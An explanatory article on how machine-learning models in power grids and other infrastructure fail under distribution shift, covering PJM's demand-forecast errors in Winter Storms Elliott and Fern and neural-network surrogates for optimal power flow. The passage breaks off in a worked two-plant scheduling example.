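# How AI systems in critical infrastructure fail when conditions depart from their training data

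## What it means for conditions to depart from the training data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has adjusted until the outputs match a set of past examples. Operators of power grids, factories, nuclear plants and vehicle fleets use such models to forecast demand, spot faults, compute schedules and steer machines. The examples always come from a limited period and range of conditions. When conditions later differ, the model's outputs can be wrong, sometimes slightly and sometimes so badly that the system around it stops working. Statisticians call this difference in conditions distribution shift, or dataset shift.

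### Where learned models sit in critical infrastructure

A US law of 2001, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The statute's opening findings, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, list telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport as examples. Because the definition depends on the consequences of a loss, it fits a power grid better than a single factory or a taxi fleet. However, all of them use the same kinds of model alongside machines that can injure people or interrupt a service.

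A learned model can have four roles in such a system. It can advise an operator who then decides, for example by forecasting tomorrow's demand or recommending which generator to service. It can optimise, choosing settings or a schedule for people or other programs to carry out. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sees potential for this in deciding how much each power source should supply (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). The model can also control equipment directly, sending its output to a valve or motor without a person in between. Finally, it can protect, by recognising dangerous conditions and shutting the process down or holding it in a safe state.

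The main official guidance on such uses is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or moves physical equipment. The agencies sort uses by layer of the control hierarchy, from field sensors up to the business network, and find predictive models mostly in the lower layers. Some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, belong mostly to the business layers, and the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

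The same wrong number has different consequences depending on where the model is used. A control-room engineer will ignore a forecast of negative demand, but an automated controller will act on it. CISA warns that under active control, a problem can escalate before operators notice. Advice is safer only as long as the person receiving it can still judge it. The agencies also expect staff who rely heavily on a model to miss problems that the model fails to detect, and to lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

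### The types of shift

Let x stand for the inputs a model receives, such as the temperature, the hour or a set of sensor readings, and let y stand for the outcome it should predict. The joint distribution P(x,y) describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. It factorises as

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y|x) gives the probabilities of the outcomes for a given input. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case in which the joint distribution in training differs from the one in use. They wrote partly to tidy up a literature in which authors used several names for one thing and one name for several things. Because the joint distribution is a product, it can change only if at least one of its factors does, and the main types of shift follow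 from asking which.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. An unusually cold winter is an example, so long as people heat their homes at each temperature as they did before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) traces covariate shift to faults in sensors and software, weather beyond what the designers anticipated, training data that over-represent some conditions, and use in a setting the designers did not intend. Sensor and software faults do not fit this definition well. One of the paper's examples is a module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 10 then stands for a different real temperature than it did in training, so the relation between the recorded input and the outcome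 has also changed.

That second kind of change is **concept shift**, in which P(y|x) changes, so the same input now goes with a different outcome. The strict definition in Moreno-Torres and colleagues also requires P(x) to stay the same. A looser definition that counts any change in P(y|x) suits infrastructure better, since the weather keeps changing while customers replace their boilers. Many authors call concept shift "concept drift".

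**Label shift** comes from factorising the joint distribution the other way round:

P(x,y) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(y), the frequency of each outcome, changes, while P(x|y) does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift and tie the choice of factorisation to the direction of cause. Temperature causes heating demand, so the natural starting point there is P(x). A fault in a machine causes its vibration, so for fault detection the natural starting point is P(y). The literature is often silent, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes, on what happens to the remaining distributions in each type. For label shift Bayes' theorem supplies the answer:

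P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

If P(y) changes, the probability of a fault given a reading will nearly always change too. Suppose that strong vibration occurs in 90% of faulty machines and 5% of healthy ones (the figures are invented). When 1% of machines are faulty, about 15% of strong readings come from faulty machines. If a bad batch of bearings raises the fault rate to 10%, about 67% do. Faults still produce vibration in the same way, but an alarm threshold that suited the old fault rate is now in the wrong place. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this shift with an extreme case, in which a class appears that was absent from the training data, so the model has no correct answer to give.

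P(x) and P(y|x) can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. The claim that they are rarer seems doubtful for infrastructure, because equipment, customers and weather all change over the life of a plant and can change in the same year.

### Change over time

So far there have been two distributions, one for training and one for use. In practice the distribution often keeps moving. Writing it with a time index gives

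P_t(x,y) = P_t(x) P_t(y|x)

and the process is non-stationary if P_t depends on t. The distinction has a practical side. After a single shift to a new and stable distribution, one new training set would be enough. Under non-stationarity no single training set stays representative.

Abrupt changes are easier to notice than slow ones. The closure of a large power station or a switch to a new parts supplier causes a visible break in the record of a model's errors. When change is slow, each day resembles the one before, and a model may lose accuracy for years while every weekly comparison looks normal. Whether a recurring change, such as a change of season, counts as a shift depends on how much of the cycle the training data cover. November is a shift for a model trained on one summer but ordinary for a model trained on several full years. After a storm or a public holiday, the old distribution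 returns, so it is risky to treat those few days as the new normal.

Some changes come from the system itself, because in a closed loop the model's outputs alter the inputs it receives next. A utility that forecasts a dangerous evening peak may ask its customers to use less power. If they comply and the peak never comes, the record shows a forecast that was too high, even though it would have been right without the warning. A maintenance model similarly affects its own data, because engineers who replace a part on its advice never learn whether the part would have failed. Lenders have long known this problem from credit scoring, where, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues recount, applicants rejected because of an earlier model are missing from the data for the next one. With robots, the loop closes within a fraction of a second, since each movement changes the camera's view.

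### A worked example: heating demand

Suppose an electricity company wants to forecast a town's evening demand from the outdoor temperature. Linear regression, which finds the best-fitting straight line through the data points, is one of the simplest tools for the job, and ERCOT gives demand forecasting from temperature and time of day as a typical use. All the figures that follow are invented. During a mild winter the company records evenings between 0 and 15 °C. Demand is 400 megawatts (MW) at 15 °C and rises by 40 MW for each degree colder, with some 20 MW of random scatter around that trend. The fitted line is

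forecast in MW = 1,000 − 40 × temperature in °C

The next winter, the temperature falls to −10 °C one evening. The line gives a forecast of 1,400 MW, which is an extrapolation, a prediction for an input outside the range of the training data. Its accuracy depends on how demand responds to such cold, which the company has never observed. If demand keeps rising by 40 MW per degree, the forecast is as good as before. But if many homes have electric backup heaters that switch on at −5 °C and add a further 60 MW of demand for every degree below that, demand at −10 °C is 1,700 MW and the forecast is 300 MW short.

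By the formulas, this is still covariate shift. The heaters were in the houses all along, so P(y|x) is the same in both winters, but the weather reached temperatures for which the company had no data. New heat pumps would change P(y|x) itself. Suppose that over several years households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, which add 20 MW of demand for every degree below 15 °C. On an evening at 5 °C, in the middle of the training range, the line still predicts 800 MW, but demand is now 1,000 MW. A check on temperatures alone would not flag the problem, because 5 °C is an ordinary input.

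| Evening | Forecast (MW) | Actual demand (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C, relation still straight | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| −10 °C, with backup heaters | 1,400 | 1,700 | 300 |
| 5 °C, with new heat pumps | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| −10 °C, with backup heaters and heat pumps | 1,400 | 2,200 | 800 |

Covariate shift can also do harm when inputs stay within the training range, though usually less. Any simple model fits some inputs better than others, and if the poorly fitted ones become more common, the average error rises. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. When they move one cluster of inputs closer to the other without changing P(y|x), the boundary the classifier learned is no longer the best one.

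The limits of the training data are easy to see with a single input but harder to see with the dozens of inputs or whole images that real models take. Each value may lie within its usual range while the combination is new, such as a cold, windless evening on a public holiday. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three situations using the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the designers built the system for. A rare European sign lies within those conditions, but the training set contains too few pictures of it. A third sign may have been in the training data, but the model still failed to learn it because of how the designers set up the training. A written limit on where the system may operate helps only with the Chinese sign.

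### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

The company will have tested its line before using it. The usual method is to hold back some of the data, say every fifth evening, fit the line to the rest and measure the error on the held-back evenings. In the example, that error is about 20 MW, which is excellent.

Between 0 and 15 °C, the town with backup heaters and an otherwise identical town without them produce the same records, so their forecasts use the same fitted line and get the same score on held-out data. At −10 °C, the forecast is right for the town without heaters and 300 MW short for the town with them. No calculation on those records could tell the towns apart, however many evenings they contained. Nor could any calculation on them detect the heat pumps, which arrive after the records end.

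A held-out score estimates the average error under the training distribution, but the company needs the average error under the distribution in use. If P(y|x) is unchanged and only the frequency of the inputs has changed, an analyst can convert the first into the second by weighting each old error by P_use(x)/P_train(x). This method fails at −10 °C, where P_train(x) is zero and there are no old errors to weight. The score can show that the line has captured a pattern rather than memorised particular evenings, but using it to predict next winter's error assumes that the training, test and run-time data all come from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues report that developers often make this "closed-world assumption".

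Testing on data from a later period or a different site is more informative, though it covers only the shifts that testers thought to try. The results are often worse. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes medical models that lost accuracy on scans from machines that hadn't supplied their training images. It also describes a drone-racing controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human pilots easily outperformed it.

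### Gradual error and collapse

A lost race shows that performance fell, but not how it fell as conditions changed. A curve can show this. The horizontal axis is the size of the shift, s, such as the number of degrees below the coldest training day. The vertical axis is performance, J(s), with a line marking the lowest level at which the system still does its job.

The system shows gradual error if J declines roughly in proportion to s and stays above that level over the shifts in question. It collapses if, at some point, a small increase in s produces a large drop in J or takes the system from working to not working. Both definitions depend only on how J changes with s, whatever the cause. Engineers speak of graceful and non-graceful failure, and CISA asks operators for mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

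Whether a failure looks gradual or sudden depends on what is measured. In the town with backup heaters, the forecast is accurate down to −5 °C and then falls short by a further 60 MW per degree. Suppose the company also keeps 250 MW of generation in reserve. At −9 °C the shortfall is 240 MW and every home has power. At −10 °C it is 300 MW, and some homes lose power unless the company can find more supply. The forecast error grew at a steady rate below −5 °C, but the service went from full supply to a power cut within one degree. A claim that a model "degrades gracefully" should therefore specify which quantity degrades gracefully. Whether a forecast error disrupts the service depends on the size of the reserve as well as the size of the error.

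Published tests often include too few points to show how performance changes as conditions move further from the training data. Two measurements, one under familiar conditions and one under changed conditions, are not enough to tell a steep but gradual decline from a sudden drop. Many shifts also have no natural unit. Temperature is measured in degrees, but there is no agreed scale for how much one camera scene or power grid layout differs from another. A change that looks small to a person may be a large one for the model.

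## Electricity demand forecasts in two winter storms

Demand forecasting leaves a fuller record of its errors than most uses of learned models, because each hour's forecast can soon be compared with actual demand. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs the transmission grid and wholesale power market for a region stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and Virginia. Its day-ahead forecast was off by at least 9,000 MW during two winter storms, too low in December 2022 and too high in January 2026. The two errors had different causes, and only the first coincided with an emergency.

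### How PJM forecasts demand

Supply on a grid must match demand from second to second, but a large power station can take hours or days to start. PJM therefore decides the day before which stations should be running. Buyers of electricity first bid in a day-ahead market for the amount they expect to need. The operator's own forecast plays no part at that stage (PJM, 2023). After the market closes, PJM compares the purchases with its forecast and orders more stations to run if the purchases look too small. An error in the forecast therefore mainly affects the safety margin.

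PJM's demand forecast starts with hourly weather predictions from three commercial vendors for 28 weather stations. PJM averages the predictions, giving more weight to the vendors that have recently been more accurate. Any error in the weather predictions carries through to the demand forecast. In the hottest weather, when demand is most sensitive to temperature, it changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, according to PJM's overview.

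A suite of models then forecasts demand from the weather. The overview describes four neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple adjustable units and can fit relationships that are not straight lines. One uses temperature and past demand. Another uses "effective temperature", which in winter also accounts for wind, and the other two are meant for sudden changes in the weather. PJM also runs programs that search the archive for days with similar weather, including one that proposes several days and lets the operator choose. Blended models average the separate results, and the whole suite updates every hour.

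Both techniques depend on past data. When an evening is colder than any in the training data, a neural network extrapolates, while a simple search for similar days returns the closest match, which will be a warmer day. Averaging the two forecasts may cancel some errors, but it adds no data about demand on such cold evenings.

Operators make the final adjustments. Each day, support staff compare the models' recent errors with their known biases and recommend changes to the control room dispatchers, and the two groups settle the forecast together. The models do worse on holidays, when schools and businesses close. Starting at least two days before a holiday, the staff check the models' errors on that holiday in earlier years and correct for any bias that recurs.

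### Elliott: demand above the forecast

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM on Friday 23 December 2022. The day before, staff and dispatchers had raised the forecast for Friday's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives the final figures as a forecast peak of 126,968 MW and an actual peak of 136,010 MW that evening. The forecast was 9,042 MW too low, or 6.6% of actual demand. For Saturday 24 December, the forecast peak was 121,723 MW and the actual peak was 131,113 MW, a shortfall of 9,390 MW, or 7.2%.

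S&P Global (2023) reported different figures, with a Friday peak of roughly 140,500 MW and forecast errors of 8% and 9% for the two days. These came from a PJM spokesperson before PJM had finished its review. PJM's report adds back the demand that customers cut at PJM's request, so its peak is the level demand would have reached without those cuts. One passage in the report puts Saturday evening's peak at about 136,000 MW, which does not fit the report's own figure for that day.

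The size of the error also depends on when PJM made the forecast. Sotkiewicz's critical review, *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (2023), traces the successive forecasts for one hour on each day.

| Hour forecast | Time of forecast | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 18:00 | 22 December, 05:45 | 123,499 | −9.3% |
| 23 December, 18:00 | 22 December, 17:45 | 125,821 | −7.6% |
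| 23 December, 18:00 | 23 December, 11:45 | 125,475 | −7.9% |
| 23 December, 18:00 | 23 December, 17:45 | 130,409 | −4.3% |
| 24 December, 08:00 | 23 December, 05:45 | 119,745 | −8.6% |
| 24 December, 08:00 | 23 December, 17:45 | 120,177 | −8.3% |
| 24 December, 08:00 | 23 December, 23:45 | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| 24 December, 08:00 | 24 December, 05:45 | 129,244 | −1.4% |

The forecast for Friday hardly changed between Thursday afternoon and noon on Friday, although the models received new data every hour. It improved only after demand had started to rise. By then the correction was of limited use because stations with about 3,000 MW of capacity needed more notice than PJM could give.

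PJM explained that the model "had never seen the conditions". Its training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included no cold as severe as Elliott's. The temperature also fell unusually fast, by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours in some areas, compared with the previous record of 22 °F (12 °C) in 2014. The storm brought strong winds, ice and snow, unusually early in the winter and just before Christmas.

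PJM's archive included higher winter peaks and equally severe cold from before the three-year training window. Sotkiewicz points out that Elliott's peaks did not rank among PJM's ten highest winter peaks. The most recent peak on his list was on 31 January 2019, about five months before the window began, so the training data included none of the ten. According to a table in PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the effective temperature averaged across the region was −7 °F (−22 °C) on 23 December 2022. It was the same on 20 February 2015 and lower, at −11 °F (−24 °C), on 7 January 2014.

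Sotkiewicz advises forecasters to "Forget about the calendar…look at the weather" and offers 30 January 2014 as a comparable day. Demand peaked that day at 136,437 MW, almost exactly Elliott's level, but he chose the day with hindsight. Someone who matched Elliott to 20 February 2015 on effective temperature alone would have expected about 143,400 MW and overshot by 7,000 MW. Older data would probably have raised the forecast, but it is much less clear how close the forecast would have come, because the archive contains cold working days and mild holidays but hardly any days that were both very cold and close to Christmas.

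PJM also considered whether the relation between temperature and demand had changed. Its staff looked at federal statistics on electric heating and found no switch to it large enough to explain why the forecasts were too low. If they were right, the forecast errors during Elliott came mostly from covariate shift. The models had no recent examples of that much cold, or of cold combined with a holiday.

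Human adjustments improved the forecast for Friday but worsened the one for Saturday. Thursday's revision reduced the error in the forecast for Friday by about 2,400 MW. On Friday morning, demand was running below the forecast. The staff preparing the forecast for Saturday attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to continue, so they lowered the preliminary peak of 124,000 MW by about 2,300 MW. The inference was reasonable given the morning's data and PJM's recent experience, since its models had tended to forecast too much demand on holidays. But the cold front was still moving into the region, and the morning's errors were a poor guide to Saturday's.

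### The misses at neighbouring grids

Other operators had similar trouble. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central plains, reported a 9% error in its peak forecasts. A spokesperson told S&P Global that SPP had too little historical data on extreme wind chill to judge its effect on demand. SPP's models may also have lowered the forecast to account for snow and ice that never came. The Midcontinent grid operator, MISO, forecast a peak of 100,033 MW for 23 December, but demand reached 105,916 MW, an error of 5.5%. MISO found no day in its December records with temperatures close to those expected for the 23rd.

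New England's grid operator forecast its peak demand almost exactly. Its spokesperson suggested that temperatures there may have stayed closer to normal, so the software had more relevant past data, and that the region relies less on electric heating. One operator is weak evidence, but its accuracy fits the explanation that unfamiliar cold caused the other operators' errors.

In Texas, ERCOT forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for 22 December, 8% below the actual peak of 73,658 MW. On 6 December it had started using an upgraded version of its main forecasting system, supplied by Itron. According to an ERCOT spokesperson, the upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice. People use less electricity on holidays, so the forecasts came out too low. This was a software fault, not a distribution shift, and it would have made the forecast too low in an ordinary Christmas week too.

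Itron denies that its software was to blame. Its director of forecasting, Frank Monforte, said that ERCOT had not had time to test the enhancements thoroughly and relied on other forecasts during the storm. According to ERCOT's own review, its officials noticed the anomaly in the days before the storm. The backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster, Calvin Opheim, reported that it produced larger errors than the Itron models would have. On this account, the fault worsened the forecasts indirectly, by leading ERCOT to use a less accurate system. The weather also contributed. ERCOT's vice-president of system operations told its board that the cold came "deeper and quicker" than national weather models had forecast.

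The episode also drew attention to the concentrated market for forecasting software. S&P Global reports that Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak load of the nine North American grid operators. A faulty release from one vendor could therefore skew several grids' forecasts in the same direction on the same day. That does not seem to have happened during Elliott, because SPP, whose error was as large as any other operator's, used systems from General Electric and Enverus as well as its own. SPP, MISO and PJM all reported a shortage of comparable weather in their records, which explains more of the errors than shared software does.

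### Power stations that failed in the cold

A forecast 9,000 MW too low would not have caused an emergency on its own. PJM expected to have about 158,000 MW of operating capacity on 23 December, roughly 31,000 MW more than it thought it would need. With demand at 136,000 MW, that capacity would still have left 22,000 MW to spare.

Power stations then began to fail, and by the morning peak on 24 December about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable, more than five times the error in either day's forecast. Most of it had broken down, frozen or run short of fuel. The total also includes about 6,000 MW of generators that missed their start times, and pumped-storage plants with too little water. Those plants normally pump water uphill at night, when power is plentiful, and release it through turbines during the morning peak. That night there was no power to spare, because stations were failing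 and even the lowest demand overnight was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

PJM had planned for generator failures at the average rate from past cold spells. In the worst hours, about 24% of its generating fleet was on forced outage, compared with peaks of 7.9% and 7.6% in the previous two winters. Owners gave PJM less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the outages. Demand response, in which customers agree in advance to use less electricity when asked, also fell short. On Friday evening, PJM expected it to cut demand by 4,336 MW, but the actual cut was about 1,100 MW.

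PJM's estimates of demand, outages and customer response all proved wrong within a day, and each error left less spare capacity than expected. The same cold raised demand and disabled power stations, so a reserve can run out if it is sized as though such errors were independent.

PJM cut exports, ran generators above their normal maximum, appealed to the public to save power and warned that it might have to lower the voltage. It did not shed load (deliberately cut off customers), but several utilities in the southeast did. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the North American reliability body, investigated together. Their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports more than 5,400 MW of load shed at different times, the largest such operation in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that links most of the eastern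 half of the continent. At the worst point, unplanned failures during the storm had put 90,500 MW of generation out of service. On Saturday morning the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, which were both cutting off customers, could get no help from PJM.

The forecast probably made matters worse. Sotkiewicz complains that PJM ordered no extra generation on 22 December to cover Friday's demand, and only small amounts once Friday had begun. A higher forecast would have given PJM a reason to act sooner. Of the stations that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had a forced outage during it. Starting some of them earlier might have revealed the faults while there was time to look for alternatives. But many would still have failed, and nobody has shown how much capacity a better forecast would have saved.

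### Fern: demand below the forecast

In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow and ice, followed by days of severe cold. On Thursday 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of about 147,000 MW for the morning of Tuesday the 27th, which would have broken its winter record of 143,900 MW, set a year earlier. On Monday evening the forecast was still 147,242 MW. Demand on Tuesday peaked at about 136,400 MW, according to PJM's preliminary data. The highest demand of the event came at 08:05 on 29 January, when it briefly reached 140,049 MW.

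The main error was in the weather forecast. PJM expected an average effective temperature of −2 °F (−19 °C) on Tuesday, but the actual figure was 4 °F (−16 °C). Temperature forecasts were too cold for most of the week, even one day ahead. PJM had arrived at its demand forecast of 147,000 MW by taking the 2025 record and adding about 2,000 MW for growth in demand and another 2,000 MW because it expected Tuesday to be 2 °F colder than the record day. That implies roughly 1,000 MW for each degree, so the 6 °F error accounts for some 6,000 MW of the 10,800 MW miss. The estimate is rough, but it leaves a substantial part of the miss unexplained by temperature.

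This was a different kind of failure from Elliott's. Tuesday was milder than the record day in 2025, so the actual temperature was well within recent experience. The demand models received the wrong temperature, so even a perfect model of how demand responds to temperature would have forecast too much demand.

Building closures explain some of the remainder. Schools and government offices stayed shut after the storm, and PJM reports that remote work has made such closures more common. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 13:00, but schools announce closures between 22:00 and 05:00, only hours before the morning peak between 07:00 and 09:00. The announcements also have no common format, and PJM has no reliable way to convert a list of closed schools into megawatts. For the models, the closures amount to a brief concept shift. If PJM could feed closures into the models, much of the apparent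 shift would become ordinary variation in their inputs.

The lockdowns of 2020 were a longer case of the same problem. Workplaces and schools closed for weeks or months, and PJM's 2023 overview marks the effect on a chart of April demand in its Mid-Atlantic area. A model trained only on earlier years would have made much the same error every day, but each week supplied new examples, so retraining could account for the change. A snow closure ends before anyone can collect enough data on it. Retraining also depends on which years the training data covers, and the three years used for the Elliott forecast included the whole lockdown period but no cold comparable to Elliott's.

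### What the high forecast cost

During Fern, PJM had enough generation to serve its customers, keep its reserves and sell emergency power to neighbours. It paid for its caution through uplift, the payments it makes when it tells a generator to run and the market price does not cover the generator's costs. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation for PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift at $805 million from 24 January to 2 February.

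Only part of that can be due to the forecast. PJM had to commit gas-fired stations by 09:00 on Friday, four days before the expected record, to be sure of having them from Saturday to Tuesday morning. Some could not buy gas for single hours or days and had to run for 72 hours once committed. Gas prices in the northeast passed $100 per million British thermal units, and about 99% of the uplift went to units that mainly burn gas. PJM also feared that stations might not start in the cold, which would have been a reason to run many of them early even with a lower forecast. Daily uplift was highest on 27 January, at $203 million by PJM's preliminary count. The forecast error was also largest that day, but gas was extremely expensive too, and neither PJM nor the monitor has separated the two effects. The monitor regards the lack of clear requirements as the root of the problem, because PJM pays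 stations for being available even if they need 48 hours to start or cannot start below 10 °F (−12 °C).

The money also bought some protection. Fuel-related outages reached about 1,600 MW at Fern's peak, compared with 9,500 MW at Elliott's. Romero Luna attributes the difference to PJM's more conservative scheduling. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the stations also had more gas to buy during Fern. Gas production in the northeast fell by about 5% during Fern and about 30% during Elliott.

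For each day, PJM published the demand that buyers in the day-ahead market had bid for at the morning peak. The table compares those bids with PJM's forecast from 18:00 the evening before and the preliminary figure for the day's peak.

| Day | PJM forecast (GW) | Buyers' bids (GW) | Actual peak (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147.2 | 137.2 | 136.4 |
| 28 January | 144.4 | 133.2 | 136.6 |
| 29 January | 141.4 | 135.9 | 139.0 |
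| 30 January | 141.7 | 132.6 | 138.5 |

PJM describes the market as "underbid", and the bids were below its forecast. But on the 27th the bids were within 1 GW of actual demand, while the forecast was almost 11 GW too high. Over the next three days the bids were 3 to 6 GW too low, and on the 29th and 30th PJM's forecast was closer. Bids are commercial decisions, not pure predictions, so they could not replace the forecast. Still, PJM could have taken a 10 GW gap between the bids and the forecast for the same hour as a sign that its forecast was unusually uncertain.

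### A good month with two bad days

PJM forecast electricity demand well in January 2026 by its usual measure, average error. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) puts that error at 1.73% over all hours of the month and 1.87% over the daily peak hours. But it also shows that PJM overestimated the peak by 7.65% on January 27 and by 5.41% on January 28.

Both can be true because the monthly figure is a simple mean. With 31 daily peaks in the month, the error on the 27th adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the average. Excluding the two bad days, the mean error is about 1.55%. A forecaster that missed every peak by exactly 1.87% would have the same average error as PJM, but its miss on a very cold day would be about 2,600 MW, far below 11,000 MW. Grid operators can routinely cover an error of 2,600 MW.

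An average also weights every hour equally, although an error of 9,000 MW matters far more when reserves are nearly exhausted than on a mild day. It usually ignores the sign of an error too, so it doesn't distinguish Elliott from Fern, even though a low forecast threatens supply and a high one mainly costs money. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the federal energy regulator and its Texas counterpart, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She added that the industry has no accuracy standard for forecasts. Operators typically aim for an error of no more than 3%, and Smith and Kimmel list the four days in January when PJM exceeded that level at the peak hour. Such a list shows more about performance under shift than the monthly figure does.

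The same weighting can affect the models themselves. Developers commonly fit a model by minimising its average error over the training data, so even if three years of records include a handful of very cold days, those days have little influence on the fitted model.

### Errors passed on from weather models

Fern and the Texas forecast both show that a demand model can fail because the weather forecast it depends on is wrong. Conventional weather models calculate future weather from physical equations. Newer models learn from decades of past weather and run much faster. If these newer models do badly in weather that was rare or absent in their training data, they will give demand models the least accurate forecasts on the days when those models are also extrapolating.

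Sun and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from the training data of an AI weather model to test whether it could forecast them after training on weaker ones. Their paper, *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training record may not contain one. This design is more informative than an ordinary test on past storms because the experimenters control what is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI and numerical models on record-breaking weather and concluded that the numerical models did better (*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). A plausible reason is that the physical equations in numerical models still hold when a record is broken, whereas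 a pattern learned from past weather may not.

A later evaluation is more favourable to the learned models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites both papers as evidence of substantial shortcomings, and tests three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. All three are probabilistic, meaning they produce a range of possible outcomes with their likelihoods. FGN predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 better than IFS-ENS, a leading set of physics-based forecasts. It also located strong winds and low pressure more accurately. Both learned models already in operational use had a larger relative advantage near cyclones than globally, on a score of how far the predicted range lies from what happened.

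These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Most storms in a real season resemble storms in the training data, and a model can predict those very well yet fail on a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Predicting a cyclone's path is also a different task from predicting how strong it will become.

PJM does not say what kind of model produced its vendors' forecasts, so Fern is not evidence against learned weather models. How well any of these systems predicts cyclone tracks is little guide to how well it would predict the temperature in Ohio during a record cold spell, and a winter demand forecast depends on that temperature.

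## Neural networks that schedule power plants when the grid changes

Once a grid operator has a demand forecast, it must decide how much each power station should produce. The cheapest stations are often far from the cities that need the power, and the lines in between have limited capacity. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generation that meets demand within the limits of lines, voltages and generators. Operators solve it repeatedly as demand changes, and researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. A wrong answer does more direct harm than a wrong demand forecast, because following a bad schedule can overload a line, while a bad forecast mainly uses up reserve.

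### The problem and its simplified form

OPF treats the grid as a set of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The full version, AC-OPF, chooses the output and voltage of every generator. Its equations are nonlinear because the power on a line depends on the product of the voltages at its two ends and on the angle between them. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

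Operators often fall back on a linear approximation called DC-OPF. Despite the name, the grid still carries alternating current. The approximation fixes every voltage at its nominal value, ignores the resistance of the lines and assumes that the angles between neighbouring buses are small. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, write the problem in matrix form. Written out term by term, it is to choose the outputs p_i that minimise

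Σ_i (½ Q_i p_i² + q_i p_i)

subject to

Σ_i p_i = Σ_i d_i

p_i,min ≤ p_i ≤ p_i,max for every bus i

−F_l ≤ Σ_i S_li (p_i − d_i) ≤ F_l for every line l

Here p_i is the generation at bus i, d_i is the demand there, and Q_i and q_i describe the cost of generating. The first constraint makes total generation equal total demand. The second keeps each generator within its range. The third keeps the flow on each line l within its capacity F_l, where S_li is the change in that flow when bus i feeds one more megawatt into the grid. A limit binds when the cheapest solution lies on it, for example when a line is full.

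A conventional solver starts afresh for each new set of loads. A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of that slow calculation, with most of the computing done once, during training (*Graph Machine Learning*, 2026). On a 300-bus test grid, *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured about 14 seconds for an AC solution from a conventional solver and 18 milliseconds from a method built on a plain neural network. This speed matters when an operator wants thousands of solutions to cover different levels of wind, demand and equipment failure. *Graph Machine Learning*, a review, separates end-to-end models, which predict a schedule directly from the loads, from models that assist a conventional solver. If a solver still finishes the job, a poor prediction may only slow the calculation. An end-to-end model has no such check unless someone adds one.

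### A grid with two plants

Suppose a cheap plant generates at $20 per megawatt-hour and serves a distant town over a line that can carry 100 MW. A dear plant stands beside the town and generates at $60. (The figures are invented, and both plants are large enough never to reach their own limits.) The cheapest permitted schedule is simple. Up to a load of 100 MW the cheap plant supplies everything, and beyond that the dear plant supplies the rest:

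cheap = min(load, 100)

dear = max(0, load − 100)

An engineer trains a neural network on loads of 60 to 95 MW. In every example, the cheap plant supplies the entire load and the expensive plant supplies nothing, so the network learns to schedule only the cheap plant. If it extends this rule to higher loads, it will still leave the expensive plant at zero.

| Load (MW) | Network's schedule, cheap / dear (MW) | Cheapest permitted schedule, cheap / dear (MW) | Line overload |
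|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 / 0 | 80 / 0 | none |
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | none |
| 105 | 105 / 0 | 100 / 5 | 5% |
| 120 | 120 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 20% |

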